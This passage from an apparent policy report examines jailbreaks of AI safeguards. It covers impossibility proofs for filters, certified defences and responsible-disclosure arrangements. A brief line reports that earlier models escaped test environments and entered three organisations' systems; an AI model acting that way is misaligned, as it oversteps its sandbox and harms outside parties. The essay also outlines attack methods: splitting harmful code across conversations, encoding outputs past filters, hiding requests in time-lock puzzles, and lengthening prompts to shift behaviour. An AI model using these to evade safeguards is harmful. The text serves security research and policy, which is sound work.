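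AI is now adding to this evidence. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) introduces a benchmark that designers can use to test new ciphers against AI attackers before anyone relies on them. AES becomes more trustworthy each time a stronger attacker fails to break it, provided that successful attacks are made public too. In December 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the secret discovery about cryptography in use was new and valid, but would not name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Outside experts suspect that it affects elliptic curves, not AES. But if the most capable attackers may be keeping their results secret, the public record is weaker evidence for any cipher.

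### The missing definition of harm

In the natural game for a safeguard, the attacker sends prompts to the model and wins if he gets a harmful answer. This game is harder to referee than the encryption game, where the referee only has to compare the attacker's guess with the coin, because the referee must decide whether an answer is harmful and nobody has a formal rule for that.

Testers work around the problem by using a substitute, such as the eight questions about chemical weapons in Anthropic's public challenge. This lets them measure whether an attack succeeds, but a safeguard could stop every attempt on those eight questions and fail on a ninth.

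Answers that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that a malicious program may consist of functions that are each ordinary. Someone could request each function in a separate conversation and then combine them. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would never see the whole program. The method works only for people who already know how to divide the task and reassemble the pieces.

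Other answers are equally useful for defence and attack, as in the Fable 5 episode, so the referee would also have to know who receives the answer and how they intend to use it.

Safeguards also lack the random key that makes a cipher's security a matter of probability. In this respect a safeguard is more like a hash function, which gives each file a short fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share a fingerprint, and a hash function is secure only in the sense that nobody can find two that do. A safeguard could be secure in the same sense if its jailbreaks were too hard for anyone to find. So far the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, taking from minutes to hours.

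#### Perfect filters

Even a precise definition of harm would not always make a perfect filter possible. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden outputs. They prove that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and allow everything else only if an algorithm can always decide whether an output is forbidden. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that do something harmful when run.

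No filter can always tell whether a program is harmful. Any computation can be built into a program that performs it and then, if it finishes, deletes the user's files. A filter that always recognised harmful programs could therefore tell whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every computation. The argument is a reduction, like the one for encryption, but the underlying problem is known to be impossible rather than believed to be hard. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar proof for AI agents and adds that no finite blacklist can cover every dangerous program.

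These theorems rule out perfect filters but not useful ones. Real models have a maximum output length, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as an enormous lookup table. For any given pattern of use, some filter also blocks every forbidden output while blocking permitted ones as rarely as you like.

A safeguard with a low average error can still fail often against attackers, because they choose their own prompts. If a service receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them from attackers, and half of those attacks succeed, the safeguard misses only one request in 200,000 but fails to stop half of the attacks. Amer and colleagues therefore want a policy to specify which errors are acceptable, how often, in what kind of use and against which adversary. They also warn that blocking more is not always safer, because a filter may withhold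 a warning or remedy that someone needs.

### Three impossibility results

Several research teams have proved more specific limits. Glukhov and colleagues studied filters that see only the model's output. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user requests, such as encryption, and that the filter does not know which transformations the user can reverse. They also count an encoded harmful answer as harmful if the user can decode it.

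Suppose that such a filter permits some outputs and forbids others. For any permitted output, some transformation would turn forbidden text into it, and the user may know how to reverse that transformation. The permitted output could therefore be encoded forbidden text, so the filter would have to block it too. Since this applies to every permitted output, the filter must either permit everything or block everything.

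*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Training can make the bad component very unlikely to determine an answer, but the model adapts to the text it has just read. Each sentence typical of the bad component raises that component's weight, much as evidence makes a hypothesis more probable.

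Let α be the bad component's initial weight, and let β measure how strongly, at a minimum, each sentence of this kind favours it on average. Let ε be how close the model must come to the bad component's behaviour, on a scale that runs from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model that close, and that its length in sentences is

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β

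If α is two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the prompt needs about five sentences. Training that made the bad component a thousand times less likely would add fewer than two more. Under this formula, making bad behaviour rarer therefore does little to lengthen the prompt needed, unless developers can remove the behaviour completely.

These values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. In one experiment, a version of Llama 2 trained to be agreeable began to turn disagreeable after about three sentences. But nobody can separate a real model into its supposed components, so the team trained a second model to stand in for the bad component. They tested attitudes such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not requests for dangerous knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable however long the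 prompt becomes, which may not be true of every harmful behaviour.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used methods from cryptography to prove that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which the maker can prepare quickly but everyone else can solve only through a long series of steps. In a tiny example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it five times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, but the maker, who knows that 33 is 3 × 11, can replace the exponent 32 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 12. 2^12 is 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33. With a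 number hundreds of digits long in place of 33 and billions of squarings, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find it without the factors.

In the proof, the attacker uses a puzzle to hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. To recognise these prompts, a filter would have to extract information from the puzzle faster than anyone believes possible. This is a security proof, with a game and a reduction, but it guarantees the attacker's success instead of the defender's.

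Ball and colleagues built their imaginary model to find and obey such requests, and they accept that its behaviour is contrived. But they argue that flaws in cryptography that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people considered an edge case until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way.

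They also proved a limit on filters for a model's output that holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. The result concerns harm that is hard for anyone to recognise in the text, as when a complicated business plan quietly excludes certain customers. Instructions for making a weapon are usually easier to recognise.

| Result | Main assumptions | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
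| Glukhov and colleagues, on output filters | The filter sees only the output, and the model can encode it however the user asks | Filters that also read the request or the model's internal calculations, and limits on who can use the model |
| Wolf and colleagues, on training | Some bad behaviour remains, and the attacker can write a long enough prompt | Complete removal of the behaviour, strict limits on prompt length, and classifiers outside the model |
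| Ball and colleagues, on prompt filters | The filter is much faster than the model and cannot see inside it, and time-lock puzzles exist | Filters as capable as the model or able to see inside it, and fast filters for models that don't obey hidden requests |

Anthropic's newest classifiers read the whole exchange and use some of the model's internal calculations, so the results on output filters and prompt filters don't directly apply to them. Even so, Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the company's strongest classifiers.

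### What certified defences guarantee

Some researchers have proved that a safeguard resists every attack of a limited kind, a property they call certified robustness. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a filter that removes words one at a time from the end of a prompt and checks what remains each time. If an attacker adds up to 20 words to the end of a harmful request, and the filter removes up to 20, one of the checks will be on the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, it will catch the prompt whatever words were added.

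A more common method, smoothing, uses a vote. Suppose a prompt has 100 words and a classifier judges random selections of ten words from it. If 95% of all possible selections look harmful, the system blocks the prompt by majority vote. An attacker who replaces five words affects about 42% of the selections. Even if every one of those votes changed, 53% would still be for blocking, so the system is mathematically guaranteed to block the prompt after any five replacements, whatever the new words are. With six replacements, about 48% of the votes could change and the majority might disappear.

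Recent work has made such methods more practical. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove random pieces of a prompt, except its fixed parts, and train the model to cope with the gaps. In tests on Llama 3, this cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The protected model scored 94.1% for usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% under an older method that works on individual characters. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a defence that also works on closed models, because it needs no access to their parameters.

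Certificates that cover only small changes to the text don't protect against most jailbreaks, because an attacker can change nearly every word by telling a different story, using another language or splitting up the request. A certificate's value also depends on whether the classifier labels the original request correctly. If it labels a harmful request as harmless, the certificate guarantees that slightly altered versions will get the same wrong label.

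Certificates for model safeguards cover only certain types of attack, as did the security proofs that AES's designers gave for their cipher. AES has also withstood every other type of attack that people have tried over 25 years, but an attacker can often switch to one that a safeguard's certificate doesn't cover just by rewording the request.

Stronger guarantees are possible for an AI agent's actions. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can block every action on a forbidden list, and no others, if it sees each action in advance and can stop it. A company could use such a monitor to prevent an agent from deleting files or sending money, whatever prompt the agent had received. The monitor would do little to stop a harmful answer from reaching a reader, because delivering text is an ordinary action and the monitor would again have to judge what the text means.

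### Two opposite conclusions about publication

Surviving open attack is good evidence that a system is secure only if the system stays the same long enough to build up a record. Cryptographers trust AES largely because it has such a record. AES has not changed since 2001, so a failed attack from 2005 is still evidence about the cipher in use today. Developers retrain model safeguards far more often, so last year's failed attacks may have been on a quite different classifier. This weakens the argument that researchers must publish their attacks because nobody can prove a safeguard secure and surviving open attack is the only other evidence.

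An attack also tests whether a safeguard is secure only if the safeguard has some real chance of surviving it. A break of full AES would be a great surprise, but most specialists already expect someone to jailbreak the next model, so another success changes few minds about whether a safeguard can be broken. The effort the attack took is more useful to know, because anyone choosing a model would care whether it took ten minutes or seven hours. The UK institute reports such figures without releasing its methods.

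The public then has to trust the institute, while any competent reader can check a published attack on a cipher. So the lack of proofs is a strong reason to publish the results of attacks, including failed attacks. It is a reason to publish the methods only if outsiders have no tester they can trust, or if other people need the method to recognise the same mistake in their own designs. The second condition applied to the 12 academic defences that Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues broke in 2025, because many people believed those defences worked.

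The impossibility theorems imply that some attack will remain, but not that any particular attack will keep working. They therefore don't show that every published jailbreak does lasting harm. A developer could block every jailbreak ever published and still be vulnerable to a new one.

The cost depends on how much of the added misuse survives the repair. In the earlier worked example, publication added 18 harmful uses a day and a quick repair took five days. Let f be the share of this added misuse that continues afterwards, and suppose the developer retires the model a year after publication. The total added by publication is then

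18 × 5 + f × 18 × 360

There are 90 harmful uses before the repair. After it, there are about 65 more if f is 1% and about 1,300 more if f is 20%. The harm after the repair exceeds the harm before it once f passes about 1.4%, so even a small leak matters if people use the model for long enough.

Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That would keep f below 1% if attackers made no more attempts than before and never altered the technique, but some would surely try more often and alter it. Among people who keep the old version of an open-weight model, f is close to 100%, and they may never all stop using it. The standing-cost argument is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, except where attackers can remove the safeguards and so don't need a jailbreak.

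Repairs themselves do lasting harm when they block legitimate work, as Katie Moussouris complained about Fable 5. But the same repair does the same harm when it follows a private report, so this is no reason to prefer private reporting to publication.

The argument also assumes that the benefits of publication fade faster than the harm. That is plausible for a minor variant of a familiar jailbreak, which developers learn little from but which may still help someone misuse a model. It is less plausible when an attack exposes a design mistake, such as the gap between Anthropic's separate classifiers for requests and answers, because other developers can learn from it long after Anthropic retires the models involved.

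## What arrangements lie between publishing everything and publishing nothing?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online or tell nobody, but they can also report it privately to the developer, publish only part of it, or pass it to an organisation that deals with every affected company. As the earlier worked example showed, how well private reporting works depends on the developer's response.

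### Reporting to the developer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the reporting routes that the main American developers offered in August 2026. Both have reported jailbreaks and would benefit from easier terms, but they quote several of the companies' conditions. In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer and subject | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main conditions |
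|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme for researchers it accepts | Finders need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even a repaired one |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Programme open to anyone, for Fable 5 only | No confidentiality agreement and no payment |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme for researchers it accepts | A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
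| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No promise of a reply or of any action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | The company's bounty programme excludes problems with model behaviour |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks fall outside its programme for security flaws |

Confidentiality agreements have a sensible purpose, since a successful test may produce real instructions for a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an agreement should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but they object to agreements that also cover everything else and have no end date. A finder who signs one can't describe the problem even in general terms after the developer fixes it, and may not be free to warn a government or another company with the same weakness. The public has no way to learn how often safeguards fail or how quickly developers fix them.

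Some capable people refuse to sign confidentiality agreements. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants gave up their right to speak publicly and had no recourse if the company rejected their submissions. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

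Google says it has no disclosure programme because jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. It relies instead on reporting tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A thumbs-down button lets the user mark an answer as unsafe but gives no receipt. The legal form has a question about why the answer was unlawful in the user's country and a warning that Google may do nothing. Neither has a place to describe the method, which a developer needs to know to block variations of it. Google's reason could justify refusing to promise a quick repair, but not making detailed reports so hard to send, because a company that needs a long time to fix a problem has more reason to hear about it early.

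Developers may also fear a flood of poor reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl, found that only one of five flaws identified by Anthropic's Mythos model was valid, according to disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The sample is tiny and software flaws differ from jailbreaks, but someone still had to check all five. The newsletter recommends asking for a working demonstration with each report, which would suit jailbreaks too, since a developer can quickly test whether a prompt works.

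Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability is another reason companies don't respond to jailbreak reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report leaves less evidence that it knew of the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, as a sign that developers worry about liability. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI later backed away from it. OpenAI's initial support shows that liability matters to at least one company, but not that any company has ignored a report because of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that understaffed or disorganised safety teams could also explain the silence.

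Developers also decide how serious each report is, often by rules the finder can't see. This also happens to established testers such as FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and knows their staff. Gleave, who runs it, finds that companies listen but dispute the severity of his findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they'll act.

### What happened to some private reports

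*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes how three companies responded when Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University reported the same jailbreaking technique to each. He wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May without getting a meaningful answer. He then emailed individual Anthropic researchers at addresses he had found on their papers, and one replied and promised to pass on his report. OpenAI answered within days of his submitting its ordinary content form, and its support staff forwarded his findings to the responsible teams. Google did not reply to two reports he sent through Gemini.

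OpenAI's response is encouraging because Rivasseau needed only a form that somebody read, not a bounty programme or personal contact. Anthropic's problem seems to have been routing, since the company employs many people who would want to know about a new jailbreak, but its public address didn't connect him to them.

Rivasseau gave the companies time by delaying his paper until September, about five months after his first report, and he still withheld his code. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Fable 5 without a setting that his attack relied on, which he had recommended removing. He would like to believe his report contributed, but he doesn't know. Finders who never hear back can't tell whether their reports made a difference, and have little reason to go to the same trouble next time.

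A company may also declare a jailbreak fixed when it isn't. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays the complaint of a researcher who found seven jailbreaks in July with staff of the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Two of them worked on Claude. He reported both, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". He says that when he tried one again shortly before the company's stock market listing, the same prompts still worked. He also says Anthropic did not answer his messages. This is one person's claim, but if he is right, either the repair never worked or a later update undid it, which can happen when a developer retrains a safeguard without rerunning old jailbreaks.

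In September 2025, Barton-Cooper began reporting a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. Some developers fixed the vulnerability, while others later released new models that still had it. He eventually published a general description of the jailbreak and its success rates on 23 models, but kept the prompt private.

These cases don't show how often private reporting fails, because people who get a prompt reply and a quick fix have less reason to write about it. Developers could show how often it fails by publishing how many jailbreak reports they receive and how long each fix takes, as Project Zero does for software flaws.

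### Anthropic's open programme

Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the export controls on Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Finders may tell other affected developers and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. These terms remove the main objections to the older programmes, since finders don't need an invitation or have to keep the jailbreak secret permanently.

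The programme covers one subject on one model. It pays nothing, though Anthropic itself has written that without well-paid legitimate channels, a finder may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Finders must also agree a publication date with the company, and the programme's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, include no deadline like Project Zero's. A company could therefore delay publication for a long time by repeatedly asking for extensions.

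Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic treats cyberattacks more openly than weapons because of government pressure, not because of any difference in risk. The timing supports this view, but the subjects also differ in ways that justify stricter secrecy about weapons prompts and answers. Defenders need to find software flaws every day, and many of them can use what a cyber jailbreak reveals. Few people have a defensive use for detailed instructions on making a pathogen, and the worst outcome would be far harder to contain. These differences don't explain why, once Anthropic has fixed a weapons jailbreak, the finder should still need permission to mention that it existed.

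### Measuring severity

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it wrote with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale could settle some arguments about severity. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level from 0 ("None") to 4 ("Critical"). Each level is several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4, measured against existing tools such as vulnerability scanners and other public models. A jailbreak scores 4 if the model's output could do severe harm and either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up. It scores lower if many of the outputs are wrong, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the good ones. A jailbreak with no capability gain goes straight to level 0.

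The second axis is breadth, on which a jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores zero. Breadth matters because a real attack usually takes several steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them.

Ease of weaponization covers only the effort an attacker still needs after learning the technique. Anthropic counts skill with language models on this axis and hacking skill under capability gain. A jailbreak might therefore help only experienced hackers and still be very simple to use.

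The last axis is discoverability. A jailbreak gets the lowest score, zero, if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential or if finding it takes months of specialist work. It gets the highest score if it is public or if anybody would think of it.

Suppose a specialist spends four months finding a jailbreak that gets a model to write expert-quality exploits for several kinds of software flaw. The technique takes some practice to use. She reports it to the developer, then publishes a full description before the developer has fixed the problem.

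| Axis | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | Works on several kinds of flaw | Unchanged |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs some practice | Unchanged |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score |

Publishing the jailbreak adds the full value of the discoverability axis to its total score and leaves the other axes unchanged. Its level rises only if the earlier total was close enough to the next threshold. Releasing a program that ran the attack automatically would raise the total further, because the jailbreak would also become easier to weaponize. If the developer fixed the weakness before publication, the technique would no longer give attackers anything on that model and would fall to level 0, although it might still score highly on another company's model.

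A jailbreak's score can also change when nobody publishes anything. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly for capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore be able to publish it safely, even if it hasn't been fixed, by waiting until ordinary tools offer the same capability.

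The scale gives officials and companies shared terms. It also limits one kind of understatement, since reviewers may raise the calculated level (for instance, when no fix from the developer is expected) but not lower it. But a developer that grades its own product still chooses the four scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want an independent expert to hear appeals and companies to publish how often managers overrule the expert.

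Giving a confidential jailbreak zero for discoverability is also a problem because attackers can find the same technique even if the reporter stays silent. Nobody has measured how often that happens with jailbreaks. A bounty based on the final level would also pay more for a jailbreak that had leaked, which Anthropic avoids for now by paying nothing.

### Partial publication by the UK AI Security Institute

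The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) told Anthropic and OpenAI about the Boundary Point Jailbreaking attack before publishing the general idea. It left out some of the details needed to repeat the attack.

Researchers often assume that withholding details will stop people from copying an attack, and UK AISI tested this assumption for one attack. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, its staff watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper and concluded that succeeding against a real product would take substantial further research. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

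That is strong evidence for early 2026, but it may not hold as AI coding tools improve. The missing details matter a great deal because the attack took months to develop but cost only about $330 to run against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's. If someone published a complete version, people without the skill to build it could afford to use it.

The institute gave three reasons for publishing at all. First, the attack exploits a general property of classifiers, so no single patch will remove it, and people who use classifiers for other purposes should know about it. Second, capable attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas. Third, the work pointed to a better defence, in which a developer looks for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

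The first of these explains why the institute did not wait for a complete repair, since an embargo lasting until then would never end if no full repair existed. The claim about attackers is plausible, since the institute considers the central idea a natural one, but the institute offers no evidence that any attacker had got far. The third is the most persuasive because defenders can act on it. The attack requires hundreds of thousands of requests, many of which the classifier flags. The institute used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and it expects that an ordinary account would probably lose access before the attack succeeded.

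UK AISI reported that both companies had developed defences against this specific attack and were testing them with the institute. Three months later, the attack still usually got past Anthropic's strongest classifiers in the company's own tests. That fits the institute's warning that better classifiers alone would not be enough, and it suggests that withholding the details was wise.

Partial publication has let defenders learn about the danger without giving most attackers a usable tool. But outside researchers can't test their own defences against the real attack and have to take the result on trust. Trusting it is easier when it comes from a government body with an established reputation than from an unknown student.

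### Rules set in advance

The institute made its decision case by case. Some organisations have instead written general rules, so that a developer knows what to expect before anyone finds a weakness. Transluce, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026.

Transluce treats a weakness as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific and feasible fix exists. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix it. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness. Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into a separate category, behavioural flaws, which includes flattering users, manipulating them and handling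 mental health badly. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any notice.

It makes sense to disclose different flaws differently because secrecy only helps with some of them. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, the public can use that information to choose a safer product, while attackers gain little from it. Giving the company two months' private notice would mostly protect its reputation. But if a universal jailbreak unlocks help with biological weapons, the details are very useful to attackers and of little use to customers.

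However, jailbreaks don't fit the first definition neatly. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities but also requires that a specific fix exist, and UK AISI believes its own universal jailbreak has none. A developer that wanted more time could dispute whether a jailbreak belongs in that category. Sixty days is long enough to retrain a classifier but usually too short to retrain the main model, so the deadline favours quick outer defences over deeper repairs. That may be acceptable, since a working classifier protects users while the slower repair continues.

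Transluce's policy allows several exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models. It may also keep back some test prompts to check a repair later, which could catch a developer who blocked only the examples it had received. If a developer does not promise legal safety to researchers or has retaliated against them, Transluce may publish without warning. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well, but an unannounced publication would expose the public to harm. Confidentiality agreements that Transluce has signed to get special access may also prevent it from following its policy.

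MLCommons faces a different problem because it publishes a benchmark, not a single discovery. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, requires people who submit attacks to make them public so that others can check the work. As Maple and colleagues describe, MLCommons instead released some of the material for its October 2026 benchmark to the public and the rest only to reviewers it authorises. It did this to limit misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to the test.

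| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and its decline under attack | Yes | Yes |
| Results for each kind of harm or attack | Only pooled across all models | For each model |
| Scoring rules and measured error rates | Yes | Yes |
| Attack prompts, templates and code | No | Yes |
| Details of the automated graders | No | Yes |

MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically do, rather than its usual harm. Staff considered how severe that harm would be, whether the material had a lawful use and whether attackers lacked information or physical resources. For weapons of mass destruction, MLCommons expects never to publish more than pooled results, since attackers could use a list of the weakest models to choose which ones to try. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety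 experts advised publishing results for each model because organisations that respond to such abuse could use them. MLCommons plans to do so once it can measure the margins of error properly.

This arrangement keeps developers from tuning their models to the test while letting somebody check it. So far, though, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is a weaker check than a review by critics with no connection to the consortium. MLCommons also gave developers 14 days' notice, which is enough time to dispute an error but not to repair a model. No repair could have reached existing copies of the eight open-weight models.

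### Finders who go outside the official channels

These arrangements can help only if the people who find flaws use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that many jailbreakers respond to restrictive agreements by publishing on X instead. Frustrated researchers do the same with flaws in ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft products, to show what can happen when a company threatens researchers or breaks its promises to them.

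In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for posting techniques openly, withheld one for fear that releasing it would lead to bans on AI models. The fear was understandable, coming only weeks after the export controls on Fable 5. It is also an unusual reason for restraint, because the concern was how a government might react to the news rather than how criminals might use the technique.

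Withholding a jailbreak keeps it from people who couldn't have found it themselves, but if the finder tells nobody, the developer can't repair the weakness. A private report would normally solve that problem. Reporting privately might not have reassured Pliny, though, because the report that led to the Fable 5 controls was also private. Finders who want to keep using a model now have to consider whether their report will reach an official who doesn't know how serious the jailbreak is. A common severity scale would help if officials used it.

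### Sharing reports between companies

Reporting a vulnerability to one developer leaves the others uninformed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share vulnerabilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to make heavy use of that agreement and publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether companies exchange jailbreaks weekly or hardly ever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose that companies share training data for classifiers, as carmakers might share records of crashes involving self-driving cars. That would let a small safety team benefit from a larger one's work, though a company may hesitate to help a competitor catch up.

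A finder outside the industry needs a different route. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, an organisation with long experience. The finder also gets a dated record of the report held by a third party, which gives the developer less legal reason to stay silent. But CERT can't force a developer to reply or fix anything. According to iGuRu.gr, the jailbreaks that Anthropic marked as resolved came from work with CERT staff, but this did not prevent the later dispute.

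Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. Someone who found a jailbreak would pass an identity check and submit it once. The clearinghouse would grade it with help from outside specialists, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that developers pay into, and release statistics on how long each model's repairs took.

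With a clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, finders would no longer have to search for an email address, sign a separate agreement with each company or accept the developer's own grade. But its store of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Developers would pay for the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need rules to stop them from influencing its grades. Telling governments immediately could also make finders such as Pliny less willing to report.

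Choosing one embargo for several companies would also be difficult. Suppose four developers have the same weakness and each has an 80% chance of repairing it within 60 days, independently of the others. The chance that all four finish in time is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so if the clearinghouse publishes on day 60, it will more likely than not expose at least one company's users. If it always waits for the slowest developer, that developer has no reason to hurry. Publishing a general description on the deadline and withholding the prompt for longer would keep some pressure on slow developers while reducing the risk to their users.

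The CNAS proposal would give much of this work to federal agencies instead. They have powers a nonprofit lacks and can handle classified information about attackers. But they also have their own interests, as the history of the NSA and cryptography shows, and foreign researchers or companies may not want to send working jailbreaks to the US government.

### Legal protection for testers

Testers who try to get harmful answers usually break the developer's terms of use, even if they intend to report what they find. The developer can close their accounts, and some testers worry about lawsuits or prosecution. Many developers promise not to take legal action over good-faith research on ordinary security flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that these promises may not cover jailbreaks if the developer excludes jailbreaks from its programme.

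American law partly protects security researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted software, with an exemption for good-faith security research that officials reconsider every three years. According to *Policy Pulse*, four petitioners asked for its renewal in 2026, and the newsletter expected it to pass without opposition. The exemption does little for jailbreakers, most of whom just type text into a service. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' terms and account bans rather than copyright law.

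The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or banning a tester, and it is unclear whether trying to extract weapons instructions from a chatbot counts as looking for a security flaw. In Britain, members of the House of Lords proposed making the government report within a year on whether good-faith researchers need a defence under the Computer Misuse Act. The Lords had not debated the proposal by early September 2026, and it would not create a defence itself.

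A clear written promise from the developer would protect jailbreakers better than any of these measures, because the developer decides whether to close their accounts or sue them. The promise would still need limits, since a criminal caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. A developer might reasonably require testers to register beforehand or to report what they find within a few days.

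Companies that share information face legal uncertainty too. A 2015 American law protects them from some lawsuits when they exchange information about cyber threats with the government or one another. Congress has renewed it only for short periods, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. *Policy Pulse* argues that this discourages sharing because a company's lawyers can't be sure the protection will last. Nobody has established how far the law covers jailbreaks, particularly those that concern biology rather than computer security.

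Private testing also depends on the developer's continued permission. In summer 2026 Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, after earlier models had escaped from test environments and got into three organisations' systems. The pause was understandable, but it shows that a developer can suspend outside testing at short notice. Anthropic now requires outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to use a secure environment with no internet access by default. An executive order of June 2026 directed US agencies to design a system under which companies can volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release.

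Mandatory reporting rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially and report serious incidents. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, followed by a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report. Lawmakers wrote it for devices and software, and it is unclear whether it covers jailbreaks of hosted models. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, and members of the public can report them too.

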